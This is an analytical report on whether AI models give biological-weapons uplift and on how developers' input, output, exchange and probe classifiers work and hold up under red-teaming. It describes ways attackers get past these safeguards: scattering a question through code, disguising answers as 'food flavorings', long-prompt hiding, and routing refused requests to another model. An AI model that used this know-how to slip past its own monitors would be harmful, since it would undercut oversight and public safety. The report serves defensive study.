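The secondary results mostly favour AI. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one of assembling the DNA. A statistical model of progress through each task gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped participants get further. AI seems to have helped people start and advance, even if it did not help more of them finish in eight weeks.

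Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks to get a more precise estimate. They found that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.42, with about an 86% probability that it helped at all. The upper end of the interval makes a factor above 2.6 unlikely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The analysis also gives no sign that small advantages on single tasks multiplied into a large one, since the estimate for the whole core sequence was slightly lower, at 1.32.

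The chat records help explain why the models did not help participants more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for the assembly task they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and the novices could not recognise the bad advice. These errors occurred even though Opus 4 had already matched or beaten human scores on a standard set of questions about assembling DNA, according to results Anthropic published in May 2025. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about equally often.

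Some obstacles had little to do with the information the models could provide. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells conveys more than reading about it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The AI group had a lower opinion of the models in the eighth week than in the second, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

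In three studies of models of roughly the same generation, the estimated benefit was 4.16 times on computer-based questions, 2.53 times in planning and about 1.4 times on a typical laboratory task. These ratios are not on a single scale, because they measure different things and a ratio can easily be large when the control group scores close to zero. Still, the estimated benefit was smaller the closer the task was to laboratory work, as sceptics of text-based tests would have predicted.

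The trial also showed that the need for tacit knowledge made the work hard for novices but not impossible, which is evidence against a stronger version of the sceptics' view. Five novices completed all three core tasks using only the internet, and more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a skill people usually acquire from a mentor.

However, none of these people had shown that they could make a virus on their own. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the DNA assembly and letting participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. The work was harder in other ways, because participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, had only eight weeks, and had no cause driving them to persist.

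### What changed with the models of 2026

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of models, and novices have had another year to learn to use them. The trial identified wrong sequences and materials as a major weakness, which better models could fix even if novices' manual skills did not improve.

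Anthropic's tests suggest that models have improved at this kind of work. On a long virology task that combined sequence design with laboratory procedures, Opus 4 scored 0.72 in May 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 0.91 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, above the 0.8 that it treats as a sign of dangerous ability. It did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. It reserves such expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3, and automatically applies the stronger safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the company's best-known measurement of uplift is still of a model from May 2025.

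Anthropic's judgements have changed faster than its published trials. In February 2026 it wrote that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups making novel weapons. In June it wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below the threshold for novel weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, states that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give practical support on others. It adds that the model could offer malicious users capabilities they could not get anywhere else.

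In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons. It also concluded, but only "with some uncertainty", that the model remained below the threshold for novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the evidence depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for novel weapons that the reviewers could identify was an RNA sequence design task from May.

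The August announcement deserves more weight than a good score on the VCT because it concerns complex tasks and a much newer model. But it doesn't specify the tasks or give scores, and outperforming an expert at a task doesn't show that a model can enable a novice to finish a project. Opus 4 also beat experts on several tests shortly before it failed to make a clear difference in the laboratory. The announcement is more relevant to trained teams than to novices.

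Anthropic describes biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". In February 2026 it said that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But those results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the work was complete.

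A low score on an easy test is reassuring, because a model that does not know basic virology cannot guide a novice through it. A high score removes that reassurance, but it does not show that the model can help with everything else a weapon requires. Once every new model scores high, the test can no longer be used to tell whether the real risk is small or large.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in 2025, when it decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which its safety framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent*, the document it published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give the meaningful help this level describes. Both companies added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger, so their decisions are not proof that the danger exists.

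*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, argues that policy should aim for more precise accounts of how AI would increase physical harm, and for realistic experiments with clear controls. The study by Hong and colleagues came closer to that standard than any company's planning trial. Its result supports the sceptics about mid-2025 models, at least against claims of very large uplift. It cannot support them about Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which did not exist at the time. Waiting for equally good evidence about each new model would always leave the evidence at least one generation behind.

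### What real users have done

Evidence from real users is scarcer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the five cases behind the CBS News report on scientists the company had blocked. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and some scientific details.

The scientists, or the resellers who served them, had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from their regions. In one case, a reseller's platform served dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform's operator built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained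 access within days.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's classifiers restricted this work to two of its weaker models, and the company estimates that the help was limited and "primarily clerical". The help it describes this way included data analysis and study design, which many scientists would consider part of the research.

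In the third case, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The proposed work aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its harmful properties. Anthropic had judged in July that Opus 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons. The other two cases concerned toxins. Both researchers described largely medical aims, and one asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports.

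Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Research on how a virus spreads can lead to a vaccine or to a weapon, and the early work may look the same. Someone who asks for vagueness might be hiding something or keeping ordinary confidentiality. Even the researchers may not know a programme's purpose. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

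The cases also reveal little about how common such work is. Anthropic selected notable examples, could see only the use of its own models, and had limited insight into customers' use of a service that kept no record of their conversations. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic takes its findings as evidence that state-linked researchers want American models and will work around the restrictions, but says the findings do not show an imminent threat from Claude's help.

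The five cases do not directly support the scenario in which AI turns a novice into a weapon-maker. They are more relevant to trained teams. At least two of the projects appeared to have access to laboratories and dangerous viruses, and such researchers do not face the practical barriers that stopped most of Hong and colleagues' volunteers. AI may instead help them plan, analyse and design faster, which a trial of novices does not measure.

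## How input and output classifiers work

The second of the six assumptions is that classifiers block most of the dangerous help at a tolerable cost. A classifier that reads more of the conversation is harder to evade but costs more to run, and much of the engineering since 2025 has been aimed at avoiding that trade-off. Anthropic has published two designs in detail, one in January 2025 and a cheaper one in January 2026.

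### One request from start to finish

If a student asks Claude how to purify a protein from bacteria, the 2025 design first sends the question to an input classifier, which reads only the request and scores how likely it is that the request is for restricted help. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request before Claude answers. This question is ordinary biochemistry, so it should pass.

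Claude then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the student sees the text as it appears. An output classifier, which reads only the answer, updates its score after every token. If the score crosses that classifier's own threshold, the system cuts the answer off partway. Otherwise the student gets the full answer and doesn't notice the classifiers.

Claude may also refuse because of its own training. Anthropic compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, since each has holes but an attacker needs a path through all of them. The input classifier also learns to block prompts that set up a code or other disguise, because an output classifier without access to the prompt could not decode the answer.

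### Building the first classifiers

Anthropic begins with a classifier constitution, a set of written rules listing permitted and restricted content. This is separate from the document of values that the company uses to train Claude. The published example concerns chemical weapons. It restricts content about acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about evading suppliers' checks on customers.

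The permitted list is much longer than the restricted one. It includes the chemistry of cooking and batteries. It also includes crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting, because a chemical-weapons classifier should ignore everything outside its subject. Some entries use words from the restricted list in harmless contexts, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up agricultural production. Training on these examples teaches the classifier not to flag text just because it contains "purify" or "scale up".

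Anthropic found that its classifiers became less robust without the permitted list, which describes what to let through. This is because a classifier that confuses harmless and harmful text needs a higher threshold to avoid blocking more harmless requests than customers will tolerate, and with a higher threshold it misses more attacks.

Anthropic then uses the rules to generate training examples. A "helpful-only" model, trained to assist with anything, writes requests across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Even this model sometimes declines, so another model finds and removes accidental refusals, which might otherwise teach the classifier that a polite refusal is dangerous. Because a model writes the examples, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without collecting real cases.

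The next step is augmentation, which produces many versions of each example without changing its meaning. Anthropic translates the examples, paraphrases them, wraps them in known jailbreaks and combines these changes. A restricted question is still restricted in French or inside a role-playing story, so each version keeps the original example's label.

Anthropic also uses automated red-teaming, in which it gives the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asks for new ones, including attacks spread over several messages or hidden in very long prompts. Training on weak attacks can make a classifier worse, so Anthropic recommends first checking that each attack draws a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. To balance the attacks in the training data, it adds large collections of harmless text, which it gets from contractors and not from customers' conversations.

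Finally, Anthropic fine-tunes existing language models on the examples, continuing their training on this one task. It built the prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and later versions from the smaller and cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. The input classifier receives the request inside a template that explains the task, then classifies it by predicting a single token.

In Anthropic's experiments, classifiers generally improved with a larger underlying model, more training data and more kinds of augmentation. Extra data and augmentation increase the compute needed for training, but a larger classifier needs more compute for every request.

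The company then tries many pairs of input and output thresholds and keeps the pair that catches the most jailbreaks while staying below fixed limits on false positives. A classifier's catch rate therefore depends on how many harmless requests its developer was willing to block.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, because text cannot be withdrawn once the user has seen it. A developer could instead hold back each answer until the classifier had checked all of it, but users would wait longer. Anthropic therefore trains the output classifier to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole answer will be harmful.

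For an answer of T tokens, let y be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p_k be the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, that y is 1. The training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T.

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability:

BCE(y, p) = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p).

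If an answer is harmful, the penalty is about 0.1 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The sum applies this penalty at every token. L_NTP is the next-token prediction loss on which the underlying model was originally trained. Anthropic keeps it, weighted by λ, as regularisation to discourage the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

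Two natural choices for p_k are the classifier's raw score at token k and the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. The raw score gives stable training because every token contributes separately. The running maximum matches how the system works in practice, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

Training on the running maximum of the scores penalizes a false alarm more than training on the raw scores. For example, suppose the classifier scores a harmless 100-token answer 0.9 at the tenth token and 0.05 everywhere else. The total penalty is about 7 with raw scores but about 210 with the running maximum, which stays at 0.9 for the remaining 90 tokens. The classifier therefore learns to keep its score low until there is good evidence of harm.

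The drawback of the running maximum is that only the highest-scoring token produces a learning signal, which can make training unstable. Anthropic combines the two definitions. If s_k is the raw score at token k, then

p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier first learns from every token and then adapts to how the system will use it.

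Even a classifier that labels every complete answer correctly could block a harmful one too late, after the user has seen harmful text. Anthropic checked for this with about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. It cut each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, leaving only what a user would have seen. A language model judged 117 of these shortened answers harmful, or about 1.2% of the attempts. By that model's judgement, the classifier usually acted in time when it blocked an answer.

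### Reading the answer together with the question

In January 2026, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers++, a redesign by Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues. It addresses two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful question into pieces, scatters them through something innocent, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer the question. The separate pieces look harmless to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The answer then looks like text about food to the output classifier, which doesn't see the prompt that explains the substitution.

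Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It first scores the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. The system stores its processing of the prompt to avoid rereading the prompt for every batch. Because the classifier sees both the request and the answer, it can connect the "food flavorings" to the instruction that introduced them. It can also catch a question split into scattered pieces when the model starts putting them together.

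The exchange classifier required no special training, because Anthropic found that its existing input classifier also worked well in that role. The success rate per attack attempt fell by more than half. But a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku now had to read the answers, which a smaller model had done before, and the cost of the safeguards rose by 50%.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive classifier

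To reduce compute, Anthropic arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second classifier, which blocks it or lets it through. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but does not interrupt the user, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

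The first stage was an internal model about a third the size of the second, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If compute is proportional to model size, the two stages together used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything (a third for the first stage plus a tenth for the second).

However, the first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, so sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would save little. Reducing the total substantially required a first stage that used almost no compute.

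### Linear probes

A language model does a great deal of calculation to choose each token. The intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers that reflect what the model has processed so far. The system normally discards them. A linear probe is a very cheap classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a score:

z_t = w · a_t + b.

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The result z_t is a logit, a score that can take any value. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 4 to about 98%, and a logit of −4 to about 2%.

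The probe adds little computation because it reads internal activations that the main model has already produced. In Anthropic's example, which uses Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times more. In earlier work from 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

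One of Anthropic's two changes to the usual training method was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger the probe on its own. In live use, Anthropic replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

The second change concerns the loss, and two short texts show why it was necessary:

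- "Chlorine is a common industrial chemical. Water companies use it to make tap water safe."
- "Chlorine is a common industrial chemical. Here is how to release it in a crowded station."

Each training label covers a whole text, so the first text is labelled harmless and the second harmful, although both open with the same sentence about chlorine. With an ordinary loss that treats every token equally, the probe is trained to classify that sentence as harmless in one case and harmful in the other. It minimises its total penalty by giving the sentence a 50% probability of harm, which is a bad estimate for a plain fact.

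Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss gives more weight to the tokens that the probe finds most suspicious:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ).

In this formula, z̄_t is the averaged logit, σ converts it to a probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s in the text. The temperature τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

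Suppose the probe gives a logit of −4 to each of the ten tokens in the harmless opening sentence and +4 to each of the ten tokens in the harmful second sentence. With equal weights, the correct low scores on the opening add about 2.0 to the loss for the harmful text. With softmax weights, they add only about 0.001, so training barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless.

The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. If one token in a harmless text of twenty has an averaged logit of +4 and the others are at −4, that token receives over 99% of the weight. The loss is about 4.0, compared with about 0.2 under equal weighting. The weighting serves much the same purpose as the running maximum in the first design, but every token can still contribute to the learning. Anthropic tested both methods on probes, and those trained with the smoothed softmax loss missed fewer attacks.

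Anthropic's summary of the redesign, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, argues that probes are also harder to fool, since an attacker can disguise a model's words more easily than its internal states. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, when they tested probes on models fine-tuned to communicate in a cipher. Probes trained on the original models still ranked a harmful exchange above a harmless one up to about 99% of the time.

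But a cipher is only one way to disguise a request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. They studied requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work, so their result may be too pessimistic for biology. Still, it is a reason not to assume that attackers can't influence a model's internal states.

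### The combined system

Anthropic's final design puts a probe in the first stage and uses both a probe and a separate classifier in the second. The two make less similar mistakes than a pair of separate classifiers does, so averaging their scores corrects more errors. When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system computes

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

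If the probe gives a logit of +2 and the classifier gives −3, the final logit is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. The classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one, but whether the system blocks the exchange still depends on the threshold. The exact weights probably matter little, since Anthropic found that equal weighting was close to the best.

If the student from the earlier example asked the same question under this design, the probe would score the exchange while Claude processed the question and wrote the answer. Usually, nothing else would happen. If the technical vocabulary raised the probe's score far enough, the Haiku classifier would evaluate the question and answer together, and the combined score would determine whether the exchange was blocked.

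In December 2025, Anthropic tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring conversations alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the combined score flagged fewer than 1% of those exchanges. The probe can be useful even if nearly all the exchanges it escalates are harmless, as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one.

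### What the classifiers cost to run

In its first paper, Anthropic estimated that two classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It based this on 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so about 97% of what the classifiers processed was input, such as earlier messages and documents. Anthropic assumed that the output classifier processed each finished answer once and that the system reused its processing of fixed instructions.

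The second paper compares four systems, with the cost of the older two-classifier design set at 100.

| System | What it runs | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One larger classifier on every exchange | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier, then a larger one on about 10% of traffic | 27.8 |
| Final system | A linear probe, then a probe and classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

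These figures are percentages of the compute the older safeguards used, not of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic's headline claim of a 40-fold reduction compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. The reduction from the previous generation is about 29-fold.

Anthropic attributes a threefold reduction in compute to its updated second-stage classifier, which came with a more efficient way of running it. This reduction is separate from those due to the cascade and the probe, and would alone have lowered the exchange classifier's compute from 150 to about 50. Running it on only 5.5% of traffic would then use about 2.8, most of the final system's 3.5.

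Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. In the same month, Amodei put the figure close to 5% for some models. Both figures may be right, because the same classifier adds a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing, and Amodei may have been counting older or additional classifiers. Either way, the added computing is now a weak argument against classifiers for a company that can build a system like this one, though wrongly blocked work is a separate concern.

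### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses two stages for biological risks, but its first stage instead checks whether content is related to biology. OpenAI describes this stage, in a passage Anthropic quotes, as "a fast, topical classifier model." If the content is related to biology, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. OpenAI activated its biological and chemical safeguards for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in 2025, on the same precautionary grounds as for ChatGPT agent.

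Recognising biology is easier than recognising a jailbreak, so a small model can probably do it reliably. The developer also does not need to predict what an attack will look like, because an openly biological question still goes to the second classifier even if the attacker phrases it cleverly.

The disadvantage is that exchanges with biology students and vaccine researchers also go to the closer check. If a university department used the model mainly for biology, that check would run on nearly all of its traffic and the cascade would save little compute. Anthropic's probe tries to pick out only suspicious exchanges from ordinary biology, which uses less compute when it works but gives the first stage a harder task. A disguise that hides the subject, such as the code about food flavourings, could be a problem for either design.

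### Google DeepMind and very long prompts

Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, according to Kramár and colleagues. The probes in their study read the user's input, not Gemini's answers. The main difficulty was handling long inputs, because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens and an attacker can hide one harmful request in an enormous amount of ordinary code.

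A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt is almost useless against an attack that takes up only a small part of a long prompt. If 100 suspicious tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, they get about one nine-thousandth of the weight in the average. In the tests, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token still missed 88% after training on short prompts.

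Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves that problem, but it gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm on a long prompt. A simple linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average missed 2% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless long prompts.

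Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. A better way of combining the scores achieved a similar overall error rate with only short training examples.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. A very low or very high probe score settles the case, and only cases in between go to a language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score never blocks anything without a further check. Kramár and colleagues' cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

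### Probes in late 2026

By November 2026, several developers had published probe designs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model and compares it with the other developers' designs. It also cites October work by the interpretability company Goodfire on cyber monitors for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

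| Developer | How the probe processes each token | How it combines tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | A turn |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Highest weighted average in a sliding window | A whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Learned weighted average with decay | A turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | A memory that it updates at every token | A single passage |

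A published design may differ from what a company runs on its newest model. Much of this work concerns cyberattacks rather than biology. For example, OpenAI concludes in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the model's safeguards must therefore stop malicious users. Alfano and colleagues caution that extending their probe to biological weapons would require suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests.

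Their main contribution is to label short passages instead of whole conversations. A language model divides each conversation into separate requests and actions, then answers a series of policy questions about each one. A harmless opening therefore gets its own harmless label, which addresses the chlorine problem. In matched tests, probes trained on these labels were much better at locating harmful passages, while probes trained on whole conversations were slightly better at telling whether a conversation contained any harm. A developer that wants to interrupt harmful answers and let safe ones continue needs to locate the harm, but one that reviews accounts afterwards may prefer probes trained on whole conversations.

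With a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless conversations, Reflection's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, reading the text with a written policy, caught 72.7%. Kimi K3 had no special training for the task, so this does not show that probes are generally better at it than language models. On isolated requests, the language models did better when the researchers allowed few false alarms. In 28% of the harmful conversations, the probe's first alert came after the first harmful passage had ended.

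Researchers are also trying to make probes less sensitive to single words. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a probe that classified a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. The problem is more serious in biology, where experts and attackers use the same terms. Anthropic noticed that its linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did.

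He et al., some of whom work at Anthropic, blame the loss function as well as the training data. A softmax-weighted loss gives the most weight to the most suspicious tokens, so a few alarming words can dominate it. Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows of text. One extreme word can still raise several scores because neighbouring windows overlap, but a second term in the loss penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. With the probe limited to flagging 1% of harmless exchanges, the new method increased the share of harmful exchanges it caught by about 36%. The tests used open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models.

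### Running a probe on live traffic

A probe needs almost no arithmetic, but using one still slows a model down. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown while holding back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared the four processors that ran Beam for 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but output per processor then fell by about 20%.

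Operators also have to decide whether the model should wait for the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that supports both options. An inline probe can stop the model before the next token but may delay every answer. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, but its warning may arrive after the user has read the text. If an inline probe takes too long to respond, the operator can have the system "fail open" and let the answer continue, or "fail closed" and stop it. Failing open gives attackers a reason to try to overload the probe, while failing closed means a technical fault can interrupt legitimate users.

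Small errors in the software around a good classifier can let harmful text through. During tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic discovered that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the software had let up to 128 more tokens through.

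## How well classifiers hold against determined users

Developers test classifiers mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the classifier. Most of the detailed public results come from Anthropic, which tested its own products and chose its own standard of success.

### What counts as a break

Anthropic accepts that a guarded model will sometimes give a forbidden answer. It aims to keep anyone from finding a universal jailbreak, which it describes as effectively turning a guarded model into one without safeguards. It chose this standard because it believes a novice would need reliable, detailed help over several months.

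Testers receive a fixed list of questions, ten in the 2024 tests and eight since then, and try to get the guarded model to answer all of them. Anthropic also has a model without safeguards answer each question. A language model turns those unguarded answers into a rubric of key information, and a grading model scores the tester's answer against it. The tester's answer counts if it earns at least half the average score of the unguarded answers.

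The half-detail rule favours the tester, since an answer can pass while leaving out the most important points. But testers must also get an answer to every question, which helps the company because an attack that fails on a single question does not count as universal. Anthropic also acknowledges that its rubrics did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from information that someone could act on.

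### The 2024 bounty

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype classifier system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, including academics, professional testers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

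Anthropic's headline figure is that participants put in over 3,000 hours of effort. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs, adjusted to match the hours participants reported, and warns that participants may have overstated their hours.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When Anthropic required the full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining all their reports.

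More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest. At most four reports could therefore have answered all ten questions and counted as universal. If the hardest question had been easier, the same classifiers might have had a different headline result.

In the strongest reports, participants mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Anthropic believes that many of their high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than an unguarded model's. The classifiers may therefore have held up better than the scores suggest. But the programme also paid for answers with only half the detail, so participants had little reason to seek more useful ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

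A larger reservation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell it. The bounty showed that a very strict classifier can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but did not establish whether a classifier lenient enough for ordinary use could do the same.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then built a version of its classifiers that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attacks concerning chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. None of the techniques in the set worked on all ten questions.

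When it announced those figures, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours each. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

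Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. Both points are fair, but volunteers still needed less than a week to find a universal jailbreak for a kind of system that had just stopped over 95% of the attacks in a large automated test.

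### Four designs compared

Anthropic published its redesign in January 2026 with results for four systems, from the older pair of input and output classifiers to the final combination of a probe and a classifier. Because universal jailbreaks are rare, Anthropic compared the systems on "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that elicited answers to at least six of the eight questions at half detail.

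| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

People who found universal jailbreaks for the oldest system reported that each took an average of 27 hours. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work.

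The rates fall steadily down the table, but they are based on very few discovered weaknesses. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final system beats the exchange classifier is weaker still, since two equally strong systems would produce a result this good almost half the time.

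Testers found eight serious weaknesses across the three newer designs in about 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand, less than half the older rate. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer designs' favour only about one time in twenty. That assumption does not hold, because skilled testers learn from their earlier attempts.

Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers the old questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier to find, which counts in the newer systems' favour. But Anthropic also cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers may have spent less time on attacks that answered six or seven, which count as serious weaknesses in the table.

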